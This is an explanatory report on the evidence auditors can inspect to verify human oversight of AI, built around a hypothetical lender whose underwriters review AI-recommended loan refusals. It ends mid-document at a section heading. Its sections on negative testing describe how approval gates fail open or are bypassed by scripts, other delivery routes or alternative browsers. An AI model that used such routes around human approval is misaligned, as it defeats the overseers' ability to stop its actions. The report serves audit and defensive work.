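# Evidence of Human Oversight of AI: What Auditors Can Inspect in Policies, Systems and Individual Reviews

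## What does an auditor look for when a company says people oversee its AI?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to monitor an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Organisations use AI to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment, and often promise that a person checks the results. The US lawyers Loring and Baptista (2026) observe in *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One* that versions of this promise appear in company policies, vendors' answers to customers, risk assessments and contracts. The promise may well be accurate, but it leaves open who checks the results, what they see, how long they have, and whether they can reject the output without penalty.

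Definitions of oversight give an auditor some idea of what to look for. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Gaube, Langer and colleagues add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to assign people to the role and train them. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. The EDPS also warns that adding a person to a process does not by itself improve the outcome.

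A hypothetical lender tells its regulator that people oversee its AI, which recommends 40,000 loan refusals a year. The lender's policy requires one of its four underwriters (the staff who judge credit risk) to review each refusal before the lender sends it. If they split the work evenly, they would each review 10,000 refusals a year.

### Claim, criteria, evidence, conclusion

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (International Organization for Standardization, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets a set of criteria. The criteria are requirements that can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies.

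What an auditor checks depends on the criteria. An auditor who measures the lender against its own policy checks whether an underwriter reviewed each refusal in time. If the criteria come from a law that demands competent reviewers, the auditor also examines the underwriters' training. When the policy is the criterion, the auditor needs other evidence that staff followed it.

Some claims are too vague to test. *The five elements*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), lists the qualities that suitable criteria need: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. "People oversee our AI" gives an auditor very little to measure. A lender could instead claim that an underwriter reviewed every AI-recommended refusal before the lender sent it, which an auditor could disprove by finding one unreviewed letter.

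The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria and records each finding as conformity or nonconformity with a requirement. The auditor then weighs all the findings to reach an overall conclusion, whose level of assurance depends on the engagement.

The auditor may work for the organisation, for a customer or other interested party, or for an independent body. Independence matters because a conflict of interest can make the information unreliable. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) suggests calling a product team's examination of its own product an "evaluation" rather than an "audit". He adds that even a strong audit does not guarantee accountability, because regulators, courts or the public still have to act on its findings.

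### Controls, and four ways to test them

In auditing, a control is a step that prevents, detects or corrects an error. The underwriter's review is a control against wrongful refusals. So is a software lock that holds a refusal letter until an underwriter approves it.

Much of the vocabulary for testing controls comes from financial auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, wrote its standards for financial statements and the controls behind them. The methods also apply to AI, because reviewing an AI's output is a control. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, audit evidence is all the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion, including information that contradicts management's claims. The auditor needs enough relevant and reliable evidence, and more evidence of the same kind cannot make up for poor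 quality.

An auditor at the lender could gather evidence in four main ways:

- **Inquiry** means asking people. The auditor asks the underwriters how they review a refusal and what would make them reject one.
- **Observation** means watching the work. The auditor sits with an underwriter for a morning. The PCAOB cautions that this covers only the time of the visit, and that people may work differently when someone is watching.
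- **Inspection** means examining records, such as the log of approvals or the settings of the loan software.
- **Reperformance** means doing the control again independently. The auditor takes a refused application, repeats the review and compares the result with the underwriter's.

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard on auditing internal control, ranks these methods in that order, from least evidence to most. Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Auditors often combine the methods in a walkthrough, following a single transaction from start to finish with the same documents and software that staff use. At the lender, they would trace one application from the customer's form through the AI's recommendation and the underwriter's screen to the letter.

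The ranking needs care when the control is a human check on an AI. If the AI's recommendation was right, a careful underwriter and a careless one will both approve it, and an auditor who repeats the review will reach the same conclusion. Reperformance is then good evidence that the decision was sound but weaker evidence that anyone examined the recommendation. Inspection is also weak when the record is only a signature. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body that represents audit firms, advises that verifying a sign-off provides little or no evidence by itself.

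### Approving each output, or watching and stepping in

The evidence an auditor can expect to find also depends on the person's position in the process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two positions that people often confuse. When a human is in the loop, the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human on the loop can stop the process or change its result, but it runs by default.

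If the lender's software holds every refusal until an underwriter approves it, the underwriters are in the loop. If the lender changed the software so that refusals went out after 24 hours unless an underwriter objected, the underwriters would be on the loop, even if they sat at the same screens and read the same files. Baum and Laux consider this move from approval to veto a change in kind, whereas older scales of automation treat it as one more step towards machine authority. The distinction does not depend on the length of the delay. Underwriters who review a week's refusals in one batch are still in the loop if the lender releases none until they approve the batch.

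A gate should produce a recorded decision for each of the 40,000 refusals a year, so a missing record is a warning sign. A switch may produce a record only when somebody intervenes. If the underwriters stopped 200 refusals last year, an auditor can't tell from those records alone whether they read the other 39,800 and agreed, or never opened them. To audit a switch, the auditor also needs some record of the underwriters' monitoring.

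Neither position guarantees real oversight. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as in the loop even when it has become routine, and they stress that the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use the position well. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe systems that include a person only to meet a requirement and do not provide for that person to use their own judgment.

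Manheim and Homewood also use "control" and "oversight" differently from auditors. They reserve "control" for operational measures taken before or while a system runs, and "oversight" for governance or review after the fact. In their terms, an underwriter's approval before the letter goes out is closer to control than to oversight. An auditor would call both that approval and a later review controls, since either can deal with an error.

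### Three levels of evidence

The evidence for the lender's claim falls into three levels, according to what it can support. The names below are working labels for a distinction that auditors, lawyers and researchers describe in different terms.

| Level | Evidence that... | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-level | the organisation has adopted rules, roles and procedures for overseeing AI | The credit policy, with its approval date, under which an underwriter must review every refusal |
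| System-level | the organisation has built, configured and staffed a particular AI system so that the required oversight can and must happen | An export of the loan software's settings, under which a refusal letter stays locked until an underwriter approves it |
| Event-level | an identified person reviewed an identified output at a stated time, and what they decided | The log entry for one application, with the AI's recommendation, the underwriter's name, the times of opening and decision, and the outcome |

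System-level evidence covers people as well as software. The lock would be weak evidence of oversight if every employee could open it, or if the underwriters had no time to read the files. An auditor would therefore want to see the settings, the list of people with permission to approve, their training records and the staffing figures. Loring and Baptista give the example of a reviewer who has the technical power to reject an output but must clear several hundred items before the end of the day.

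Any level can exist without the others. The lender might have an excellent policy but use software that sends refusals automatically. It might have a working lock that no policy mentions and that a software engineer could remove at any time. Or an underwriter might have studied one application closely and left detailed notes, although neither the policy nor the software required it. That file would be good evidence about one refusal but not about the other 39,999.

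The gap tends to show when someone asks about a particular case. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) describes an inquiry into why a firm's system gave one complaint low priority. The firm can produce policy-level evidence, in this case an ethics statement and a governance chart, but not the event-level evidence needed to answer the question, which is a timestamped record linking the input, the system's output, any human review and the final routing.

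### Older and newer versions of the distinction

Financial auditors have long asked two separate questions about a control. The first, design effectiveness, is whether the control would meet its objective if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. The second, operating effectiveness, is whether the control is working as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence.

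One of these two questions, design effectiveness, spans two of the three levels, policy and system. The credit policy requires a review, but whether that review could catch a wrongful refusal depends on what the underwriter's screen displays and how many files arrive each day. An auditor therefore could not judge the design from the policy alone.

To assess operating effectiveness, an auditor relies on event-level evidence, but one log entry is not enough because the control has to work over a period. The auditor also uses system-level evidence, since permissions and training records help show whether the underwriters have the necessary authority and competence. For the software lock, which operates without human judgment, tests of the system may supply most of the evidence. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that relies on a person, provided the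 company's general controls over its information technology are effective. But the lock and the review are separate controls, so the lock can work on all 40,000 refusals even if the underwriters approve them without reading them.

Loring and Baptista, writing in August 2026, apply auditors' reasoning to AI and distinguish three layers. The stated control is what a company promises in a policy, contract or presentation. The operating control is the mechanism for keeping that promise, including the reviewer's time, training, information and practical authority. The evidence of operation is the record that the mechanism worked in a given case or over a given period. In their view, companies often treat a written policy as a working control and a ticked box as proof that the control worked.

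Loring and Baptista's layers closely match the three levels, with one important exception. Policy-level evidence documents the stated control, system-level evidence documents much of the operating control, and event-level evidence belongs under evidence of operation. But Loring and Baptista also put system configurations and permission records under evidence of operation, while this report treats them as system-level evidence. The difference arises because their layers separate a control from the records about it, while the three levels sort the records by what they can support. An export of the software settings is a record, but it supports a conclusion about how the lender set up its system and does not identify anyone who reviewed a particular refusal.

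*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) starts from the same gap between declaring that oversight exists and proving that it took place. Its list of things to verify includes staff training and the handling of exceptions, which are largely matters of how an organisation runs a system. It also includes rejection rates, reasons for rejection and time spent, which come from combining the records of individual reviews. The paper cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading actual cases alongside the numbers.

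### The object of the audit is a different question

Writers on AI auditing also use "levels" or "layers" in a different sense, for what the auditor examines. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three kinds of audit for systems that generate text. A governance audit examines the organisation that designs and distributes the model, a model audit examines the model before its release, and an application audit examines a product built on the model. Diakopoulos still used the same division in November 2026.

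The type of audit doesn't determine the level of evidence an auditor uses, so governance audits aren't limited to policies, or application audits to individual reviews. An auditor examining only how a developer governs its AI might use evidence from every level by reading the policy on risky releases, checking that the release software enforces it, and asking for the record of who approved one particular release. A model audit could measure how often the lender's AI wrongly recommends refusal without producing any evidence that an underwriter reads the recommendations.

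Gaube and colleagues describe another set of layers, based on how oversight works and who does it. In real-time oversight, a person corrects single outputs before they cause harm. In systemic oversight, developers or others watch for patterns across many outputs and may retrain the system. In compliance oversight, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. The lender may need all three, and each requires different evidence. If the lender says that a specialist checks every quarter whether the AI has started refusing more applicants than it should, an auditor can ask for the rule that requires the check, the monitoring tools and staff that make it possible, and the dated record of the last check.

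## What does a written policy prove?

An auditor who asks the lender how people oversee its AI will probably first get documents, such as the credit policy, a list of who is responsible for what, and perhaps a certificate from an outside body. These are all policy-level evidence. The rest of the audit depends on some of them, but the auditor has to test them like any other evidence.

### The documents and how to test them

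| Document | What the auditor checks | A problem the auditor might find at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| AI or credit policy | Who approved it, when it took effect, which products and decisions it covers | The board approved it in March, so it did not apply to January's refusals |
| Role assignments | Whether the people named still hold the roles and know that they do | The manager responsible for AI oversight left in June |
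| Committee minutes | Dates, attendance, the papers members saw, whether anyone carried out the decisions | The committee "noted" a report on the loan model and asked no questions |
| Register of AI systems | Whether it is complete | It omits a tool that summarises applicants' bank statements |
| Training records | Who took which course, when, and whether the course covered the task | One of the four underwriters joined after the course |
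| Risk procedures | Whether staff applied them to this system and repeated them after changes | The risk assessment describes a version of the model that the lender has replaced |
| Management-system certificate | Who issued it, against which standard, for what scope, until when | It covers the head office but not the subsidiary that makes the loans |

The date printed on a policy is weak evidence of when the policy applied. The document's version history is better evidence, and the auditor can compare it with the minutes of the meeting where the policy was approved.

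The register is the hardest of these documents to test, because the auditor has to find what it leaves out. ENSafrica's *Can Your AI Survive An Audit?* (2026), a briefing from an African law firm, suggests that many organisations will struggle first with identifying the AI they use. Employees use public AI tools without approval (known as "shadow AI"), and suppliers build AI functions into ordinary software. An auditor who only checked that a sample of the systems in the register existed would miss both. The auditor has to look for AI systems in other sources, such as invoices, software inventories or interviews, and check whether each one is in the register.

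Training records show that staff attended, but the auditor has to ask staff to learn whether they know the policy. IT Brew's *More than one-third of IT pros aren’t confident employees know AI policies* reports a 2026 survey of 241 IT professionals, of whom 35% had little or no confidence that colleagues using AI knew their company's rules on AI use and data security, and only 12% were very confident. These are opinions about colleagues. An auditor can get better evidence at the lender by asking each underwriter separately what the policy requires them to do with a refusal.

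### What a policy does establish

The lender's policy gives the auditor a standard to check practice against. Without it, an auditor who found an unreviewed refusal letter could not tell whether an underwriter had broken a rule or the lender had never made one.

A policy can also assign responsibility, if its authors write it precisely enough. "The business will ensure appropriate human oversight" assigns responsibility to nobody. ENSafrica takes a typical clause, under which high-risk AI outputs must be subject to human review, and lists what an auditor may reasonably ask about it:

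- Who conducts the review?
- Which outputs do they review?
- Does anyone record the review?
- Can the reviewer reject a deficient output?
- Is there an escalation path for incidents?

The lender's policy covers the first two questions and requires the review to happen before the letter goes out. It does not cover the other three, which the auditor could report as a weakness before opening any loan files.

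A policy is a commitment that others may be able to enforce. The lender can discipline an underwriter who ignores it. If the lender repeats the promise in a contract or in a statement to its regulator, the customer or the regulator may hold the lender to it. AI developers' published safety frameworks are similar commitments. At least one EU code accepts policy-level proof.

### What does not follow from "every refusal"

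Suppose the key sentence in the lender's policy is: "An underwriter must review every AI-recommended refusal before the lender sends it."

A written instruction for underwriters to review refusals does not prove that anyone has reviewed one. Its wording would be the same if the underwriters had ignored it since the board approved it. An article from ISACA, an association for IT audit, security and governance professionals, makes the same point about review boards and published AI principles, which it says "express intent, not proof".

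The policy also doesn't prove that the underwriters can follow the instruction. Each underwriter would have to review 10,000 refusals a year, or about 45 a day over about 220 working days. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take seven and a half hours a day, leaving almost no time for other work. The auditor can't tell from the policy whether the lender has planned for this.

The words "every refusal" also cover less than they seem to. If the lender buys software that screens out some applicants before they reach the loan system, staff may not count those applicants as refusals. The lender could then sincerely report full compliance even though nobody reviewed those cases. And because the sentence covers only refusals, it doesn't require anyone to check a loan that the AI wrongly recommends granting.

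Even where a review took place, the policy doesn't show how thorough it was, because it doesn't define "review". An underwriter who glanced at the AI's score and one who reread the whole application could both say they had complied.

An auditor can often draw a firmer conclusion from a gap in a policy than from a good clause. If the policy exempted loans under £1,000, the auditor would know without seeing any records that the lender does not require a review of every refusal, even if it has told its regulator otherwise.

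### When people follow the policy and it still fails

The underwriters might follow the policy faithfully and still miss wrongful refusals. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined this possibility in the public sector by comparing what policies require people to do with research on what people can do.

Green gathered 41 documents by searching for recent legislation, following academic and news coverage, and looking through material from the vendors and managers of risk-assessment tools. Of these, 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned controversial tools that American courts and a child welfare agency use to predict risk. He then read each document for its central principle and found three approaches:

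- Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means.
- Fourteen emphasised that a person must keep discretion over the decision.
- Seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green judged all three inadequate. A ban on "solely" automated decisions, read literally, does not apply once any person is nominally involved, which gives organisations a reason to add a rubber stamp. Discretion does not help much if people use it badly, and he cites evidence that they do. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention.

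None of the seven documents precisely defined "meaningful" oversight, but they suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information. Green found little support for these proposals in the research. In some experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Other studies found that people deferred too readily to automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to check them.

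Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies call for. He also argued that the policies themselves cause harm by making flawed algorithms look safe and shifting blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it. At the lender, that would mean blaming an underwriter for a wrongful refusal caused by a workload of 45 files a day.

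The study has limits as evidence about any particular organisation. Green compared the 41 policies with existing research and did not measure how they worked in practice. Much of that research came from experiments, courts and policing, and all of it predates today's AI systems. He also reported contrary evidence from an evaluation of the child welfare tool, which found that staff were able to override many of its errors. He left open how much design changes could help, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. But he doubted that design or training could solve the problem completely, since organisations tend to adopt algorithms that outperform people and then ask those same people to check them.

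Later writers, including the EDPS and Gaube and colleagues, still see a role for human oversight, but they ask for more than a person's presence. Green proposed that a government agency should have to publish its evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval, before it may use an algorithm. An auditor can similarly ask the lender what evidence it had, when it wrote the policy, that an underwriter can recognise a wrongful refusal.

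### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Unlike the lender's own documents, a certificate shows that somebody outside the lender has examined how it manages AI. The main standard for this purpose is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system". The final draft of a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, defines this as the connected parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives for AI, together with the processes for achieving them (ISO, 2025).

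Under ISO/IEC 42001, top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, make sure staff are competent and know the policy, audit itself, and correct the faults it finds. It must also justify which of the controls listed in an annex it applies and which it leaves out. A lender that met the standard would therefore have most of the documents in the table above.

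An independent certification body decides whether the organisation meets the standard. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, the body's auditors first review the organisation's documents and readiness, then check whether it has put the system into practice. They return for surveillance audits, and the organisation needs recertification every three years.

The auditors work from samples. At the lender they might read the risk assessment for the loan model, interview two underwriters and follow a handful of refusals through the process. A certification audit can therefore include some system-level and event-level evidence. But the auditors use those refusals to judge the management system and do not check the rest of the 40,000.

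ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO published in July 2025, adds requirements for the certification bodies themselves. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body, links its specific competence criteria to the newness of the certification market. The final draft of the standard deals with three matters that affect how much weight a certificate deserves:

- **Competence.** The audit team needs knowledge of AI methods, the relevant law and the client's line of business. The draft accepts that one person may not have all of it.
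- **Independence.** A certification body may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name.
- **Audit time.** The calculation uses the number of people who take part in developing and running the client's AI, with adjustments for other factors. The lender's headcount, rather than its 40,000 refusals, is thus the starting point for how long the auditors stay.

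The resulting certificate covers the management system, within a stated scope and based on the evidence the auditors sampled, but not the loan model. The final draft treats certification of an AI product as a separate scheme with its own mark, although a product certifier may use the management-system certificate to avoid repeating tests. Even product certification would not show that an underwriter reviewed a particular application. In principle, the lender could keep its management-system certificate in a year when the underwriters missed 300 reviews, provided it had noticed the failures and was correcting them.

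An auditor who receives a certificate should therefore read its scope and ask for the audit report behind it, including any nonconformities. The auditor should also check who holds the certificate. If the lender bought its AI from a certified supplier, the certificate covers how the supplier manages AI and is not evidence about the lender's underwriters. ENSafrica says that a supplier's compliance with such standards gives "a degree of comfort" but does not remove the customer's own legal duties.

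### How many organisations have a policy, and how many test it

AI policies are now common, though many are limited. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) found that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025, while 30% had a limited policy and 25% had no active one. The respondents worked in fields such as IT audit, cybersecurity and privacy, so they probably knew their organisations' policies better than most employees did.

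Compliance Week and konaAI's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026) asked 193 compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders, "Is your organization currently using AI tools?" The answer options also rated the organisation's governance. About 25% answered yes with strong governance, 33% yes with moderate governance, and 25% yes with limited governance. The respondents were rating their own organisations, and konaAI, which sponsored the survey, sells compliance software.

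Figures on testing are harder to interpret. Klokner (2026), in *AI in the Audit Room*, writes that most organisations have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works. Yet Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their audit plans, and an interviewee in AI Magazine (2026) cites a survey in which 79% of organisations audit or test AI models. These claims can all be true, since organisations may plan assessments they have not completed, or test a model without testing the human review.

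Surveys of confidence seem to conflict even more sharply. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) found that 78% of 950 senior business leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. But O'Bannon's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* reports a survey by the audit firm Schellman in which 74% of 525 US professionals believed they could pass an AI compliance audit today. Part of the difference probably comes from the wording, since a person can believe they would pass without being strongly confident. The samples also differ, since Schellman surveyed people who evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI and may have been judging their own work. Only 27% of them called their governance programmes fully mature.

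Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026) provides the figures closest to the lender's situation, from the 50 banking executives in the same survey. Of these, 62% said their boards had established AI governance policies or expectations, but only 18% were sure they could pass an independent audit of their AI controls. They were also more likely than executives in any other industry surveyed to say their controls were untested. The percentages are rough because the sample is small.

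An earlier ISACA release (2026) covers oversight in practice, using the same poll of 3,400 professionals. Only 36% said that people approve most AI-generated actions before they take effect, and 20% did not know how people oversee AI decisions in their organisation.

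## What shows that a particular AI system is governed?

After reading the lender's policy, the auditor has to check whether the loan software enforces the review of every refusal and whether the underwriters have what they need to do the reviews. An organisation may run dozens of AI systems under the same policy, each with its own settings and staff, so the auditor needs this evidence for each system.

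At the lender, system-level evidence would include:

- the configuration of the live software, including which refusals go to an underwriter and what happens if nobody responds
- the permissions, which determine who can approve a refusal, who can change the settings and which automated accounts can send letters
- the approval gate that holds each letter, with the results of any tests of it
- the logging settings, which determine what the software records and how long it keeps the records
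- the screen that the underwriter sees when deciding
- staffing records, such as rotas, leave, training and other duties
- version histories and change approvals, both for the AI model and for the software around it

Gaube and colleagues separate the architecture of oversight, which is its fixed parts, from the process, which is the flow of information as people monitor a system and step in. They count the time an organisation gives reviewers as part of the architecture, along with the staff and software. Most of the items above document the architecture. An auditor has to put a case through the process to learn about it.

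### Eight elements of a working control

Loring and Baptista list eight elements for testing whether an AI control works in practice: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. An auditor can use these as a checklist for the underwriters' review.

| Element | Question at the lender | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What sends a refusal to an underwriter, and can a refusal miss it? | Routing rules |
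| Actor | Who can approve, and who covers when they are away? | Permissions, rota |
| Information | Does the underwriter see the whole application or only a score? | Reviewer's screen |
| Authority | Can the underwriter reject the recommendation without paying a price for it? | Permissions, performance targets |
| Timing | Does the review come before the letter goes out? | Workflow settings |
| Evidence | What does the software record about each review? | Logging settings |
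| Response | What happens to the application after an underwriter rejects the recommendation? | Workflow settings, test results |
| Feedback | Do the people who maintain the model learn about those rejections? | Error reports, change approvals |

The trigger needs testing even when it looks like a simple number. Suppose the lender decided to send underwriters only the refusals the AI was unsure about. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, shows how much such a rule can depend on details that no policy mentions. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight configurations that differed in such things as whether the instructions included examples. Accuracy was similar across the configurations, from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yorke then applied the same hypothetical rule to each, sending any output with a score below 0.99 to a person.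 The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the outputs, depending on the configuration.

If the lender's refusals varied as widely, the same threshold could send anywhere from 360 to 16,400 cases a year to the underwriters. Some of the spread probably comes from how Yorke extracted the scores, because some configurations took the score before the model had given its final answer. But the lender's software could have the same problem, and an auditor who read only the threshold would not notice it. The auditor should therefore count how many cases the rule sends to review.

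Loring and Baptista warn about screens that show a result and an unexplained confidence score. An underwriter with such a screen has the formal power to overturn a refusal but little basis for doing so. Depending on the case, a reviewer may need the original documents, the decision criteria and the model's known limitations.

A reviewer's authority depends on incentives as well as permissions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends replacing nominal claims that a human is in the loop with explicit tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to exercise independent judgment. At the lender, the auditor could test for protection by reading the appraisals of the underwriter who most often rejects the AI's recommendations. A daily target for files cleared would also be relevant.

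Timing is harder to assess when the AI is an agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps by itself. Loring and Baptista point out that a person who approves the goal at the start may not have approved the data the agent consults, the messages it sends or the records it changes. If the lender's AI marked applicants as refused in a shared database before an underwriter opened the file, a lock on the letter would come too late to prevent that.

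### Following one application from start to finish

A walkthrough lets the auditor check most of these elements on a real case. At the lender it could go as follows:

1. Pick a refused application from the list of applications received. The review log would be a poor place to start, because a refusal that bypassed review would not be in it.
2. Compare the customer's form with the data that reached the AI.
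3. Note the version of the model, its recommendation and the rule that sent the case to an underwriter.
4. Sit with the underwriter and see what the screen shows, what it leaves out and which buttons work.
5. Check that the log entry matches what happened.
6. Find the letter and compare the time of its release with the time of approval.

At each important step, the auditor asks the staff what they understand the procedure to require. The PCAOB advises asking questions that go beyond the single case, so the auditor learns about other types of transaction. For example, an underwriter might mention that joint applications arrive through a different program.

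Under the PCAOB's standard on internal control, walkthroughs that include inquiry, observation and inspection are ordinarily enough to evaluate a control's design. Depending on the risk, they may also provide enough evidence that the control operates effectively. A walkthrough of one application would provide little evidence about 40,000 human judgments, but it could be enough to show that the underwriter's screen lacks the applicant's income.

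The auditor should watch the live system, since a prepared demonstration is easier to manipulate. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) criticises the province's procurement agency for using such a demonstration when choosing suppliers of "AI scribes", which draft medical notes from recorded consultations. The agency gave vendors two simulated recordings and let them produce the notes offline. The vendors signed statements that they had not edited the notes, but they could have processed the recordings several times or altered the results.

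### Inspecting the settings

A walkthrough covers the path that one case took, so the auditor also checks the settings to see which other paths exist. The auditor asks for an export of the settings from the live system and watches someone produce it, because a screenshot may be old or come from a test copy. The auditor then compares the routing rules with the policy. This can reveal a fault without opening any case files. For example, the policy may cover every refusal while the software skips applications from existing customers.

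The list of permissions should contain the four underwriters and anyone who formally covers for them. Former employees, shared accounts and engineers with unlimited access all weaken the gate, as does anyone who can both change the routing rule and approve that change. An export shows the settings only at the moment it was made, so the auditor also needs the change history to know how the software worked in, say, February.

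Correct settings may protect only one way into a system, so an auditor who checks only those settings can miss a gap. Ontario's public service gave its staff Microsoft Copilot Chat, an AI assistant, with a data protection feature that turned on automatically in the Edge browser. The Auditor General of Ontario found that staff could bypass the feature by using Chrome or Firefox without logging in to their work account.

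### Rejecting an output and trying to get it through

In a negative test, the auditor has a reviewer reject an output and then checks that every route to carrying it out is blocked. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes such a test for AI agents that write and change software. The test belongs in a contained environment, because a gate that fails on the live system would let a real action through, such as the lender sending a letter to a customer.

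Adapted to the loan software, the test has these steps:

1. Set up a test copy and confirm that its settings match those of the live system.
2. List every route by which a refusal can reach a customer, such as email, post, the customer website, the overnight batch and any script that staff use when the main program is down.
3. Have an underwriter reject the AI's recommendation to refuse a loan, then try to send the refusal by each route. Check the stored status of the application as well as the screen.
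4. Approve another refusal and then change the reasons in the letter. The software should ask for a new approval.
5. Cancel a review, let one time out and try to reuse an old approval.
6. Switch off each component that the gate depends on, such as the database of approvals, and check that the letters stay locked.
7. Ask the underwriter which risk the review is meant to catch, and compare the answer with what the software lets them see and stop.

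Step 6 is to check whether the gate "fails open", meaning that it stops blocking when one of its parts breaks. Engineers sometimes choose this so that a fault doesn't halt the business, but at the lender it would release unreviewed refusals while the software was faulty.

Jarmak applied the audit to an approval queue from the author's own systems. The queue was built to reserve certain decisions for people, and it failed the audit. Missing components let scripts bypass the step where the system should have waited for a person. The software also did not validate how it constructed commands, so a person's approval of a proposal gave less assurance about the command that then ran. Another of Jarmak's systems had a check that was supposed to block code changes until someone had reproduced the fault, but it stopped blocking them when a program it needed was missing.

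These cases come from one developer's systems, and Jarmak does not estimate how often gates fail this way. But the cases show that a gate can fail even when the reviewer is careful. A diagram of the queue or a list of its approvals would not have revealed the bypass.

Jarmak judges gates by four conditions from a 2024 framework by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must be able to stop or change the action, have access to the relevant evidence, be free to use their own judgment, and intend to do the job. A negative test mainly checks whether the reviewer can stop the action. The framework has no empirical validation, so meeting all four conditions does not guarantee that a reviewer catches errors.

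The test also covers only the routes the auditor knows about. Comparing all letters sent in a year with all approvals could reveal a route nobody had listed.

### Whether the reviews fit into the working day

Even if a gate passes every test, the underwriters can still have too little time to review each file. If all four worked all 250 business days, each would have 40 files a day, which leaves at most 12 minutes per file in an eight-hour day.

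The real figure would be lower. With the 220 working days assumed earlier and six hours of reviews a day, each case would get about eight minutes. If one underwriter left and the lender didn't replace them, the other three would have nine minutes a case, even with a generous 250 full days.

The auditor then needs to know how long a proper review takes, and can time an experienced underwriter on a few complete files. If a review takes 15 minutes, the lender would need 10,000 hours of review a year, but four underwriters working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, supply only 8,000. The lender would need at least a fifth underwriter, or fewer refusals to review. Otherwise the underwriters must be cutting some reviews short, working overtime or missing cases.

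This calculation is quick and can disprove a claim of careful review before anyone reads a log. Underwriters with 30 minutes a case might still approve everything at a glance, so having enough time doesn't prove that they reviewed cases carefully. The auditor should repeat the calculation when circumstances change. The PCAOB lists changes in transaction volume and key personnel among the factors that affect how risky a control is.

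### Why the lock needs less retesting than the underwriter

The PCAOB allows auditors to rely on an earlier test of an entirely automated control, a strategy it calls benchmarking. The reason is that such controls generally don't break down through human failure. At the lender, the auditor would test the lock thoroughly in one year and treat the result as a baseline. In the next year, the auditor could conclude that the lock was still effective without repeating the same tests, on two conditions:

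- The lender's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective, and the auditor continues to test them.
- The auditor verifies that the lock has not changed since the baseline.

Benchmarking suits stable software, especially a purchased product whose vendor doesn't let customers alter the program. It works less well when the control depends on tables or parameters that staff can edit. For example, the lock might rely on a list of decision codes that count as refusals. If the lender introduced a new code for "declined, smaller loan offered" and nobody added it to the list, those letters would go out unreviewed even though the lock's software hadn't changed. The PCAOB gives a similar example, in which a control designed for files with only positive amounts stops being effective once negative amounts appear. The auditor therefore has to establish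 a new baseline from time to time.

None of this applies to the underwriter's judgment, which can change without any entry in a change log. The underwriter may have slept badly, started to trust the AI more or been given twice as many files. A careful review in March is evidence about that review and, to a lesser extent, about the underwriter's ability. It doesn't show that the reviews in October were careful, so the auditor has to examine a sample of human reviews from across the period.

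An AI model is also a poor candidate for benchmarking, even though it is software. Yorke ran one configuration five times with the same instructions and settings, and any two runs disagreed on an average of 2.78% of the labels. The label changed at least once across the five runs for 5.42% of the questions. Yorke also requested the model by a general name instead of a dated version, which lets a provider change the model without the customer changing anything. If the lender used a second AI to decide which refusals needed human review, the auditor could benchmark the fixed rule that acts on that AI's scores but would have to keep testing the scores themselves.

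### What public auditors have found

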